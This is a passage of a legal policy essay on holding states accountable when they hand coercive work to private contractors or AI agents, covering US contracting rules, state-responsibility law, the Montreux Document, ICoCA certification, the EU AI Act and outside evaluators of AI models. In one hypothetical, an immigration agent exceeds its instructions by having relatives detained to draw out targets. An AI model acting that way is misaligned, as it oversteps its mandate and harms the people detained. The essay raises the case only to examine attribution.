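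Other writers would base the rule on the function being performed. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments cannot legitimately leave to algorithms, however capable the algorithms become. The core includes any exercise of coercive power, and a human must be present when the decision is made and answerable for it. Read literally, this would forbid automatic speeding fines as well as automatic arrests, so a legislature would need to add a threshold of severity before adopting it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to produce and enforce law, and argues that this would challenge any theory that bases the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins.

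### A rule written for contractors

The American ban does not clearly cover software. The FAR's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) applies to "all contracts for services", and its stated purpose is to keep contractors from performing inherently governmental functions. Suppose an agency buys a licence for an AI agent, installs it on government computers and lets it run criminal investigations. A company whose employees did this work would break the rule, but the agency can argue that it bought a product, which its own staff operate, and that no contractor performs the function. If government programmers had built the agent, the rule would not apply, because there would be no contract.

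The rule can arguably be read more broadly. Vendors often sell AI as a continuing service that runs on their own computers, which looks much like a contract for services. The ban also forbids using contracts "for the performance of" reserved functions, without specifying that a human must perform them. On this reading, a subscription to an AI investigator would be unlawful, while a copy of the same software on the agency's own machines might be lawful, though the difference would not matter to the person under investigation. The drafters probably assumed that an official would make any decision a contractor did not, but an AI agent could now make it instead. As worded, the ban therefore applies to some AI agents and not others, depending on how the agency acquired them.

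The examples raise a similar problem. Both versions of the rule reserve the "application of regulations" for officials. If a vendor's engineers decide how a regulation translates into a score, or what score gets someone flagged, they come close to deciding how the regulation applies. An agency could still describe this work as technical support, and it would certify that description itself.

Some agencies have promised to act as though the ban covered software. US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, told bidders for one contract that it might use AI to summarise proposals and identify their strengths, weaknesses and risks. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes the command's assurance that it "will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool". The notice treats AI as something that could be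 given reserved functions, which the FAR does not do explicitly.

The promise concerns purchasing, not coercion, but it shows how hard such an assurance is to check. According to the notice, the system does not save the reports it generates, so a losing bidder could not compare the AI's assessment with the official's decision. Burr & Forman, a law firm that advises contractors, doubts that bidders would have much recourse. In a separate case that the US government's audit office decided in January 2026, the company Salient CRGT alleged that an agency had relied on AI in place of its evaluators, then dropped the argument, apparently for lack of evidence. A detainee relying on a similar promise would usually be in a weaker position than a bidder, who has lawyers and a right to protest.

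### Whether giving decisions to software is unlawful delegation

US constitutional law also limits delegation, whether or not there is a contract. Congress may give an agency power only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and courts are wary of letting private parties exercise government power. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone and internet subsidy scheme because the company only advised and the agency kept the power to decide. This might seem to imply that an agency must also keep that power when it uses software.

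Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that even letting a machine-learning system decide need not break these rules. Such a system needs a mathematical goal, which is more exact than the loose phrases courts have accepted from Congress. Officials choose the goal and can change it. Courts distrust private delegates mainly because companies may pursue their own interests at the public's expense. An algorithm has no such interests, so on this view it is closer to a measuring instrument than to a contractor.

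The argument works best for the systems it was written about, which predict a defined quantity, such as the probability that a defendant will miss a court date. Even with these systems, somebody has to turn a legal standard into a number, and an official who leaves that to the vendor has delegated a policy choice to a private party. The argument fits AI agents less well. An agency usually instructs an agent in ordinary language, but the vendor has already set the mathematical goal during training. The agent then chooses many of its own intermediate steps. The claim that software has no interests is also harder to defend than it was in 2017, given the limited evidence of self-interested agents that Kolt cited in earlier work.

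More recent work focuses on how agencies should delegate rather than whether they may. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) considers using AI systems to help govern AI, and borrows its conditions from administrative law. Under these conditions, delegation should supplement the legislature's work in a limited way, the systems should give reasons and follow set procedures, and the public should take part in making the rules. The paper suggests that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings and its written reasoning could eventually give the public more assurance than it gets from human agencies. That would be an advantage over contractors, but only if the techniques can show why a system acted rather than just produce a plausible explanation.

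*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that an agency undermines the state's right to govern through law when automation weakens the reasons it gives, its records or the public's chance to appeal, and warns of "governance by no one". This objection holds even if Coglianese and Lehr are right about the Constitution. It applies to a simple fixed-rule program as much as to an agent if the people affected cannot get an explanation or a review.

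Applying any of these limits to an agent requires evidence of who gave it which powers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. A court deciding whether an agency had unlawfully delegated an arrest decision would have to establish both from other records.

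## When the state itself is responsible for its delegate

When a state delegates a coercive task, lawfully or not, international law has its own test for attribution, meaning whether the delegate's conduct counts as the state's. Attribution matters to victims because a state is easier to find than the guard who fired or a company that has since changed its name, and it can usually afford to pay compensation.

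The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat the central ones as customary law, which binds states even if they never signed anything. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. If a soldier lawfully shoots an enemy fighter, the shooting is attributable to the state but does not breach an obligation.

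### Four articles and one shooting

On 16 September 2007, guards from the US company Blackwater opened fire on traffic in Nisour Square, Baghdad, and killed at least 14 civilians. The company protected US State Department officials in Iraq. The team's leader had taken the convoy out of the fortified Green Zone against an order from Blackwater's own command. The analysis below applies the articles to the killings, but no international court has decided whether the killings were acts of the United States.

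Article 4 makes the conduct of every state organ an act of the state, and an organ is any person or body with that status under the state's own law. If soldiers had fired in Nisour Square, the shooting would automatically have been an act of the United States. Blackwater's guards were private employees, so a claimant would have to show that the company depended completely on the United States and was independent only on paper. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set that test in a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, and a company with its own owners and management almost certainly fails it.

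Article 5 extends attribution to people and bodies that are not state organs but are empowered by the state's law to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", provided they are acting in that capacity at the time. It readily covers private prisons, since the commission's commentary, published with the articles in *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, gives the example of security firms that work as prison guards and have powers of detention and discipline.

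Guarding diplomats is harder to classify, because the commission did not define governmental authority. Its commentary points to a society's history and traditions, the content and purpose of the powers, how the state conferred them, and how far their holder must account to the government. The victims of Nisour Square could argue that running armed convoys in a war zone is an army's work. The United States could answer that its purchasing rules let contractors do most security work, and that a contract is not a law conferring public power. Accepting that answer would reward a state for classifying a dangerous task as ordinary business.

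Under Article 7, when an organ or an Article 5 body acts in its official capacity, the state is responsible for its conduct even if it exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers demanded money from a French citizen and had him shot when he did not pay. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their rank and barracks. If Article 5 covered the Blackwater guards, the United States could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the order to stay in the Green Zone.

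Article 8 applies to people with no official powers who in fact carry out an act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The ICJ interpreted this strictly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped choose their targets, yet the court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to it. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt it for state responsibility. The State Department hired Blackwater and gave it rules on the use of force, but no evidence suggests that the department directed the shooting, so the shooting probably could not be attributed to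 the United States under Article 8.

The case would therefore depend on Article 5. *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?* argues that the ICJ's habit of relying on Articles 4 and 8 has let states benefit from abuses by private military and security companies (PMSCs) while disclaiming responsibility. It proposes asking whether the function is inherent to the state, and contends that customary law already supports this reading of Article 5. Courts would then focus more on what the guards did and less on the paperwork used to hire them. They would still need to agree on which functions are inherent to a state, and other countries have accepted neither the American list nor the Israeli prison ruling as an answer.

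### What the Montreux Document restates

Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, began work on the non-binding Montreux Document in 2006. Part I restates existing law without creating new obligations, and Part II recommends good practices. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations now support it.

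Part I sorts duties by a state's relationship to the company. A contracting state, which hires the company, may not outsource tasks that the law of war reserves for the state's own officers, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. It must do what it can to make the company obey that law, and must pay reparation for violations attributable to it as a state. The territorial state is where the company works, and the home state is where the company is registered or based. Both must ensure respect for the law of war as far as their power allows. All three states must prosecute or extradite people suspected of the gravest war crimes. At Nisour Square, the United States was both the contracting and the home state, and Iraq was the territorial state.

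Under Part I, signing a contract also does not in itself make a state responsible for everything the company does. If a guard robs a shop on a day off, the state is not responsible for the robbery, because the act is not attributable to it under any of the four articles. But if officials knew that the company hired violent men and did nothing, the state may have breached its own duty to take reasonable steps to protect people. Ballesteros Moya, in *The Privatization of the Use of Force*, treats the breach of such positive obligations as a separate basis for state responsibility. This is often the more practical claim against a contracting state, since it requires no proof that anyone directed the guard.

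Because Part I only restates the law, governments could support it without taking on new obligations. It also leaves the disputed points unresolved. A government that denied in 2007 that its guards exercised governmental authority could still deny it today while supporting the document.

### The same articles applied to an AI agent

Suppose an immigration ministry runs an AI agent that chooses people to detain and sends patrols to collect them, and the agent picks a lawful resident. The agent is neither an organ nor a person, so Article 4 does not apply to it directly. But the ministry is an organ, and so are the officials who gave the agent its goal and let it issue orders, and the officers who lock the resident up. The detention is therefore the ministry's own act, and the agent is a tool it used.

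Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* gives sustained attention to state responsibility, which she finds most of the debate on military AI does not do. A state may be responsible for its use of a system, and also for failing to ensure, when developing or buying the system, that it complies with international law. It may also incur responsibility in connection with what other states or private actors do. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI complicates individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility, because a commander always authorises the weapon's deployment.

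This seems right on attribution, and it gives victims an advantage they lacked against contractors. A ministry that replaces a guard company with its own software can no longer argue that someone else committed the act. A claimant also does not need to prove effective control, because Article 8 concerns people outside the state and no such person has acted.

If a contractor runs the agent, the result depends on the contractor's legal position, as it did for Blackwater. Where the law empowers a company to detain people, Article 5 covers what the company does with software as well as what its guards do by hand. It is unclear whether Article 5 covers a company that only traces addresses, so the claimant may need Article 8. Software could make state direction easier to prove, because an official who writes the agent's instructions or sets its threshold for action leaves written evidence. A ministry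 leaves much less evidence if it buys finished results and lets the company choose its own tools, as ICE does with skip tracing. Even then, an officer who arrests the wrong person at the traced address is a state organ under Article 4, whoever found the address. The gap in state responsibility concerns harm that the company does itself, such as unlawful surveillance of a household.

Suppose the ministry tells the agent to find people with deportation orders, and the agent departs from its instructions by having their relatives detained to draw them out. Article 7 refers to an organ, person or entity that exceeds its authority, and software is not obviously any of these. One solution is to treat the departure as a fault in the ministry's tool, which leaves the detentions attributable to the state through the officials who put the agent to work. Pacholska suggests that it might be fairer to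 regard future weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework as agents of the state, much like organs. Article 7 would then cover their unauthorised conduct. Both approaches lead to attribution, but the first requires no change in the legal status of software.

It is harder to hold the state responsible when a contractor's AI agent disregards its instructions. If the contractor falls under Article 5, Article 7 applies to it as well. If the claim rests on Article 8, the commission's commentary draws an awkward distinction. A state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally accept the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully, but if it had effective control of the operation, their conduct is attributable to it even when they disregarded its instructions. A government has good grounds to deny such control when an agent works for hours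 without supervision.

### Proving what the state knew

Besides attributing the conduct to the state, a claimant must show that it breached an obligation. The articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether the claimant must prove knowledge or intent depends on the obligation at issue. Detaining a person without any legal basis can violate human rights law even if every official acted in good faith. The law of war usually judges an attack by what the commander knew or should have known at the time, and genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. Software has no intent that a court would recognise, so when an obligation requires a state of mind, the claimant must show that people involved with the software had it.

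Human Rights Watch explains why this is difficult. A model's output may come with no readable reasons, its data may be unknown, its errors may arise from interactions between components, a government or vendor may keep it secret, and its use may be undocumented. An output can therefore be unreliable in ways that neither the operator nor a later report reveals, and a commander might truthfully testify that nothing on the screen gave cause for doubt. If US forces carried out the Minab school strike, the dispute shifts from attribution, which is simple, to whether their commanders did enough to find out that the building was a school.

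Pacholska blames older defects in the law of war, particularly its unclear treatment of mistakes, rather than AI. The legal uncertainty does predate AI, but it matters more with AI targeting, which can produce many more errors that each look reasonable to the person who approves them.

Human Rights Watch offers an argument that doesn't require claimants to prove the commander's state of mind. The law requires attackers to anticipate the effects of their weapons, so using a system that nobody has tested well enough to predict can be a breach even if no civilian dies. Claimants would then challenge the decision to field the system, using its test results and legal review as evidence. A government that knew a program's error rate and used it anyway would struggle to plead ignorance. Israeli officers, for example, reportedly knew that some of Lavender's identifications were wrong. A government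 might respond by measuring errors less, which is a reason to make testing a duty in itself.

The government usually holds an AI agent's logs, so a claimant may lack direct proof of what happened. The ICJ faced a similar difficulty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. Because Albania had exclusive control of the area, the court let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, and concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. A claimant could make the same argument against a state that alone holds an agent's logs, though no court is known to have accepted it.

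### What states agreed in 2026

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, addressed this problem of evidence. As Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, its recommendations asked governments to assess the risks of military AI in more detail and to document decisions so that accountability remains traceable. The recommendations are not binding, and only 35 of the 80 states represented at the summit signed them. The United States and China did not sign.

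The chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, Jeroen van der Vlugt, told the conference that the rule that a human must trigger each weapon was outdated even for conventional systems. He wanted regulations to assign responsibility across the chain of command and the whole life of the system. His proposal fits the law of state responsibility fairly well, since that law has never required a human to trigger a weapon for its use to be attributed to the state.

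The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. Decision aids such as Maven, whose proposals a human approves, seem to fall outside this description. But the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the boundary is unclear, because the group dropped an earlier requirement that the parts be functionally integrated. Sensors and analytical software might therefore count merely because they can feed data to an autonomous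 weapon.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provided that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also required states to have effective internal means of investigating possible violations. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair confirmed when presenting the final report to delegates that it still contained measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

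The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It warned that weapons built to attack people could spread to law enforcement, where officers may use force only as a last resort.

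Other governments wanted no new law. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey denied that the report's references to human judgment and control set any standard beyond existing law. On this view, the elements would list duties that states already had, as Part I of the Montreux Document does.

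The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting to negotiate rules immediately. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Because these talks concern weapons, any treaty they produce would probably not cover an agent that selects migrants for detention.

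### How often states have paid

No international court is known to have ordered a state to compensate the victims of a PMSC. Ballesteros Moya devotes part of her study to the lack of precedents and state practice, and neither seems to have emerged since. The articles require a responsible state to stop the violation and repair the harm, but they do not provide for punishment. After Nisour Square, the US embassy offered victims' families condolence payments, which did not amount to reparation under the articles.

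The poor record has more to do with a lack of available courts than with the rules on attribution. The articles set up no tribunal. The ICJ hears only cases between states, and only with their consent, so a victim needs a government willing to bring the claim. Iraq depended on American troops in 2007, so it had little reason to sue. Regional human rights courts accept claims from individuals, but only against member states, and a government can dispute whether its duties extend to what its contractors do abroad. Immunity usually protects a state from suits in another country's courts.

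The closest successful claims concern armed groups. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the ICJ refused to attribute the conduct of one Congolese rebel movement to Uganda, although Uganda had supported the movement. It still held Uganda responsible for its own soldiers and, in the district it occupied, for failing to prevent abuses by other groups. In 2022, 23 years after Congo first sued, the court set compensation at $325 million and awarded it to the Congolese government, not directly to the victims. Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, but the United States rejected the judgment, and Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991.

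A ministry that runs its own AI agent could not use the defence that protected Uganda from responsibility for the rebels it supported. Anyone wrongly detained would still need a court with jurisdiction over the state and, at the ICJ, a government willing to sue.

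## Licensing, industry codes and certification

Licensing can stop an abusive company from working without anyone having to win a lawsuit. A government or an industry body sets a standard, an outside body checks whether companies meet it, and a company that falls short loses its licence or its customers. This works only if the outside body finds the breach and losing the business hurts the company.

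In January 2009, sixteen months after the shooting in Nisour Square, the Iraqi government refused Blackwater an operating licence. The US State Department then let the company's contract to guard diplomats in Iraq expire, and many of the guards moved to Triple Canopy, which took over the work. The refusal hurt the company, which lost a major contract, much more than the people who had worked on it.

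### What Montreux advises

Part II of the Montreux Document contains 73 good practices for governments that hire, host or license security companies. A state that hires these companies should take particular care when outsourcing work that could draw guards into combat. It should choose companies on their past conduct, finances, training and internal rules as well as price, and make sure that subcontractors meet the same standard. The states where companies work or have their headquarters should license them through a central authority with enough staff to check their backgrounds. That authority should monitor the companies and be able to suspend or revoke their licences. It can also require companies to post a bond, which they forfeit if they misbehave.

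Governments are free to ignore this advice, and many have no similar system. A state that does not license these companies cannot penalise them by revoking a licence. The *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2017), by a UN panel of independent experts, presented a study of the laws of 60 states. The panel's head, Gabor Rona, told the Human Rights Council that it had found "more regulatory gaps than good practices", according to Scoop's *Calls for new international standards on private military* (2017).

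### An industry code and its association

The 2010 International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers applies directly to companies. Its signatories promise to use force only when necessary and proportionate, and to guard or question detainees only when a state has specifically hired them to do so. Signing was easy, and more than 700 companies had signed by 2013. That year, governments, companies and civil society groups founded the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) in Geneva to check whether companies kept their promises. Members had to pay fees and accept monitoring, and only 135 companies had joined when the association launched.

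Membership has since grown slowly. ICoCA had 177 member companies at the start of November 2025, according to its annual report (ICoCA, 2025), and 189 the following April, according to board minutes (ICoCA, 2026). Governments, companies and civil society each hold four of the board's twelve seats, so the industry cannot outvote the other two groups together, but it still helps judge its own members.

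Of the 177 companies, 85 were certified, 70 were affiliates and 22 were transitional members. To become certified, a company usually hires an accredited auditor to certify it against a management standard such as ISO 18788, and ICoCA then reviews how it handles human rights. Affiliation is a lower tier that many companies join as their first standard. According to the certificate that ICoCA (2024) issued to NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, its transitional membership is based on a successful review of its written policies and a commitment to obtain certification before the end of 2026. A client that asks only for "ICoCA membership" may therefore hire a company whose guards no auditor has yet assessed.

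People who say that a member company harmed them can complain to the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA). ICoCA examines whether the company's own grievance procedure offers a fair remedy, and it can recommend another route or help the two sides settle. It cannot award damages. If a company refuses to cooperate or correct a breach, ICoCA's board can suspend or expel it.

In 2025 ICoCA received nine complaints against security companies, had seven active compliance concerns and expelled nobody. It turned away another nine complaints because they were about other kinds of business. These numbers are small for companies that work in more than 100 countries and sea areas. Members may be behaving well, and the association's staff told the board that they seldom find significant problems at recertification because they monitor members continuously. But few victims may have heard of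 the association, or few may see a point in complaining to a body that cannot compensate them. The annual report says that most victims of private security abuses remain without justice.

ICoCA's visit to the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania shows that its inspectors can learn a lot on site but have limited authority. In April 2024, UN human rights experts alleged abuses at the mine and mentioned the certified company that guards it. That December, in its first field-based review, ICoCA interviewed guards, managers, police and local residents. It found no credible evidence against the company. But its remit covered only private security, so it did not investigate the Tanzanian police who also work around the mine. If police and guards share a task, certification can clear the guards without explaining the abuse.

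### Which clients insist

The association depends heavily on clients to make its standard matter. According to its board minutes, clients drive about 90 percent of market demand, and recent growth is largely due to tenders in places such as Iraq and Somalia that call for certification. Some private clients also call for it. Every security company on the East African oil pipeline, in which TotalEnergies is an investor, has to be a member.

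Switzerland has the strongest requirements of any government. A Swiss law in force since 2015 obliges companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland to sign up to the code, and Swiss embassies require ICoCA certification in their contracts. The US State Department has made ICoCA membership a condition of its main programme for protecting diplomats overseas, and the British Foreign Office has asked for it in similar work. The Pentagon requires its security contractors to follow a recognised standard such as ISO 18788, but not to join ICoCA. Ten governments are members of ICoCA and, according to the minutes, years of effort to recruit more have had limited results.

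These requirements concern security work abroad and do not apply to the companies that detain or trace migrants for ICE inside the United States. The government is the only customer for that work and writes its own terms.

Subcontracting is another weak point because a certified company can pass work to a smaller, uncertified firm. The board listed stronger oversight of such arrangements as a priority. ICoCA's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) pointed out that the annex to an EU law on corporate due diligence singles out the risks of contracted security. That law might have added pressure from large clients, but EU legislators have since narrowed it to the very largest companies.

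### The companies that never join

The usual criticism of voluntary codes is that the worst companies don't join them. Russia's Wagner Group is the standard example. It first appeared in Crimea in 2014 and later fought in eastern Ukraine, Syria, Libya, Mali and other African countries, where its fighters committed grave abuses. *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law* (Orlando, 2025) describes how useful Wagner was to the Russian government, which could deny responsibility for the group's actions. A client that wants deniability has no reason to require certification, and Wagner faced no threat of expulsion because it had never been a member.

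Andrea Orlando, an Italian politician, wrote the report for the legal affairs committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of national legislators from 46 countries. The committee unanimously approved a draft resolution in December 2024. It judged non-binding frameworks such as the Montreux Document "insufficient" because their gaps often prevent victims from getting redress, and concluded that only a binding instrument could adequately guide states. It also listed minimum duties that it thinks states already have under human rights law, including licensing companies, assessing human rights risks before authorising an operation, and requiring enough insurance to compensate victims.

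Wagner's example does not clearly support binding rules. Orlando notes that Russian law expressly prohibits private military companies, so a binding rule already existed and Russia chose not to apply it. A treaty that Russia declined to ratify would have been no more effective. For this reason Orlando set Wagner aside and concentrated on companies that operate legally. The argument for binding rules is stronger for those companies, because a court or regulator in their home country could enforce the rules.

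The committee also wanted to keep the voluntary instruments. Among its minimum duties is a requirement that companies adhere to the International Code of Conduct, which would turn a voluntary promise into a condition of doing business. ICoCA argues that the market is already having a similar effect, since clients that insist on certification make responsible practice "mandatory, not optional". That is true for those clients, but it does not protect people whom a company detains for a client that does not require certification.

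DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises governments on security institutions, defends the existing frameworks on different grounds. Its *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) accepts that the present rules leave an "impunity gap" but argues that a new instrument will succeed only if it builds on the Montreux Document and the code. Starting again could mean losing standards that governments and companies already recognise. DCAF has a stake in this because it helps run the forum of states that support the Montreux Document and has a joint project with ICoCA. Its argument still has some force, given how slowly the alternative has progressed.

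### Nine years of treaty talks

Governments have discussed a UN instrument on PMSCs since 2017. The negotiating group's mandate leaves open whether the result will be binding, so even a successful negotiation might produce another set of recommendations. The group last met from 27 to 30 April 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the delegates that an effective international framework was needed (speech republished in Isenberg, 2026, *High Commissioner Türk*).

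The delegates did not agree on a text. According to DCAF, some states said that parts of the draft conflicted with their own law or with treaties they had already joined, and others feared an unnecessary burden on companies that operate lawfully. DCAF thinks these concerns are legitimate and would let each state choose how to carry out its duties. It also wants the instrument to specify when a country's courts may try crimes that security companies commit abroad, and to give victims a right to effective remedies. The rule on jurisdiction would matter most to someone harmed in a country with weak courts, but governments are also most protective of their control over such rules.

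### When the security company sells software

Both the Montreux Document and the code define a security company by the services it provides, whatever it calls itself. Vincent Bernard, a former adviser to ICoCA who wrote its study of new technology, argues in *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies* that the definitions are still too narrow because their drafters were thinking of armed guards. He notes that a revised UN draft of March 2025 covers intelligence, investigation, satellite surveillance and technical support to armed forces, including in cyberspace. He thinks this could cover the services of companies such as Palantir.

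The campaign group Privacy International goes further in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, arguing that any private company providing surveillance services for security or military purposes is a PMSC. If negotiators agreed, a state might have to license the vendor of a targeting system as it licenses a guard company. It would be difficult to decide which vendors provide "services". A firm whose engineers work alongside an army and adjust its targeting software seems to provide security services, while one that only sells a database seems like any other supplier, but many vendors fall somewhere between the two.

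The UN's experts on mercenaries devoted their September 2026 report to technology, after asking for evidence on its use by mercenaries and PMSCs, according to Small Wars Journal's *Call for inputs* (2026). When they presented their findings, they warned that these groups' increasing use of AI, drones and new surveillance tools threatens human rights, as ABC Color's *Expertos alertan sobre el creciente uso de tecnologías como la IA* (2026) reported. The warning covers contractors that use AI, but not a ministry that buys an AI agent instead of hiring a contractor. The Citizen Lab's *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026) urged states to stop relying on private firms for digital operations altogether, because nobody holds those firms to account.

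ICoCA and the foundation ICT4Peace have published a toolkit on the responsible use of technology. ICoCA also plans to add human rights indicators on technology to its monitoring and is considering a revision of the code. Bernard proposes that companies should have to review whether a new technology is lawful before they use it, much as states must review new weapons. Since most security companies buy their technology, he expects much of this control to come from purchasing standards. Under his proposal, a skip-tracing company that used an AI agent would have to show that it had checked the agent, but only if its client or its licence required it to comply.

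### Checking the AI itself

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a licensing system for AI in coercive work. It classes many uses by police and immigration authorities as high-risk, including software that assesses whether a person might commit a crime or helps officials examine asylum claims. Vendors must document such a system's accuracy, manage its risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible before they sell it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the checks work. Systems that public authorities already use by that date have until August 2030.

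Under the EU AI Act, vendors of most police and migration systems check their own systems and sign a declaration that they comply. Systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data can require an outside assessment, but a vendor that fully follows the EU's technical standards may avoid it. The act is less strict in this respect than ICoCA, which requires certified guard companies to have an outside auditor.

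Breaching the EU's AI Act has much heavier consequences than breaching a voluntary code. A national authority can order a system off the market and fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act also binds the customer, which no voluntary code can do. A police force has to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs and assess the effect on people's rights before first using it. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The act exempts military and national security uses. Vendors and authorities register police and migration systems in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot see, so a person wrongly flagged by one of these systems could not look it up.

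In the United States, the nearest equivalent is voluntary outside evaluation of AI developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

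Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is more accurate about their access than their power, because a bank examiner reports to an authority that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. A developer might lose customers or investors after a damaging report, but the report would not revoke its permission to sell.

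| Check | Who checks | Who pays | Cost of failing | Is the state customer bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICoCA certification | An accredited auditor, then ICoCA | The company, with some government funding for ICoCA | Expulsion, and the loss of clients that require membership | Only where its own law or policy requires members |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Usually the vendor | The vendor | Withdrawal from the market and fines | Yes, outside military and national security uses |
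| Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | METR and other outside organisations | METR has traditionally refused payment from developers; unclear for the others | A critical report | No |

Embedded assessors have an advantage over certifiers of guards. ICoCA had to travel to Tanzania and rely on interviews, while an embedded assessor can keep testing a model as it changes. Continued testing matters because a vendor can replace the model behind an agent within weeks, long before a certificate would come up for renewal. But testing the model covers only some of what can go wrong in coercive work. An agent that behaved perfectly in every test could still send officers to the wrong house if an agency gave it an old address.

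An assessor also cannot control what a government does with a model that passes. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* argues that AI companies are finding they cannot honour their own privacy commitments once they work for armed forces and governments. This is a campaign group's judgement, but developers do have an incentive to relax their own limits, since one that enforces them strictly can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

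The AI Act deals with this better than the voluntary schemes, at least as written. If a European immigration ministry buys a general-purpose agent and instructs it to choose which asylum seekers to investigate, the ministry takes on the vendor's duties under the act, because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose that the vendor did not intend. The ministry would then have to document the agent's accuracy and declare that the agent complies with the act. In most such cases, though, the ministry itself would make that declaration.

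## Contract terms and government purchasing rules

A government that buys a service can write its own rules into the contract, without waiting for a legislature or a certifier. The agency sets a standard for the work and sends inspectors to check that the company meets it. If the company falls short, the agency can withhold part of the payment until the problem is fixed, or deduct the money permanently. It can also end the contract and exclude the company from future work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), exclusion generally lasts no more than three years, and agencies may use it to protect the government but not to punish the company.

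As written, such a contract meets all four conditions for accountability. Its weakness is that the agency judging the contractor also needs the work done.

### Two penalties in nearly three years

*ICE Does Not Fully Use Contracting Tools* (2019), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, examines in detail how ICE used these powers at 106 detention facilities, which together held more than 25,000 people on an average day. ICE had paid their operators more than $3 billion since October 2015. Each facility had to meet one of three sets of national detention standards. Between October 2015 and June 2018, inspectors and ICE's own monitors recorded 14,003 deficiencies, including failures to tell ICE about sexual assaults and to pass on allegations of staff misconduct.

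In that time ICE imposed two financial penalties. One followed three years of repeated failures, mainly in health care and mental health care. The other followed a Labor Department order about underpaid wages and was unrelated to any deficiency the inspectors had found. The deductions came to about $3.9 million, or 0.13 percent of what ICE paid, an average of roughly $280 per deficiency. ICE withheld no payments.

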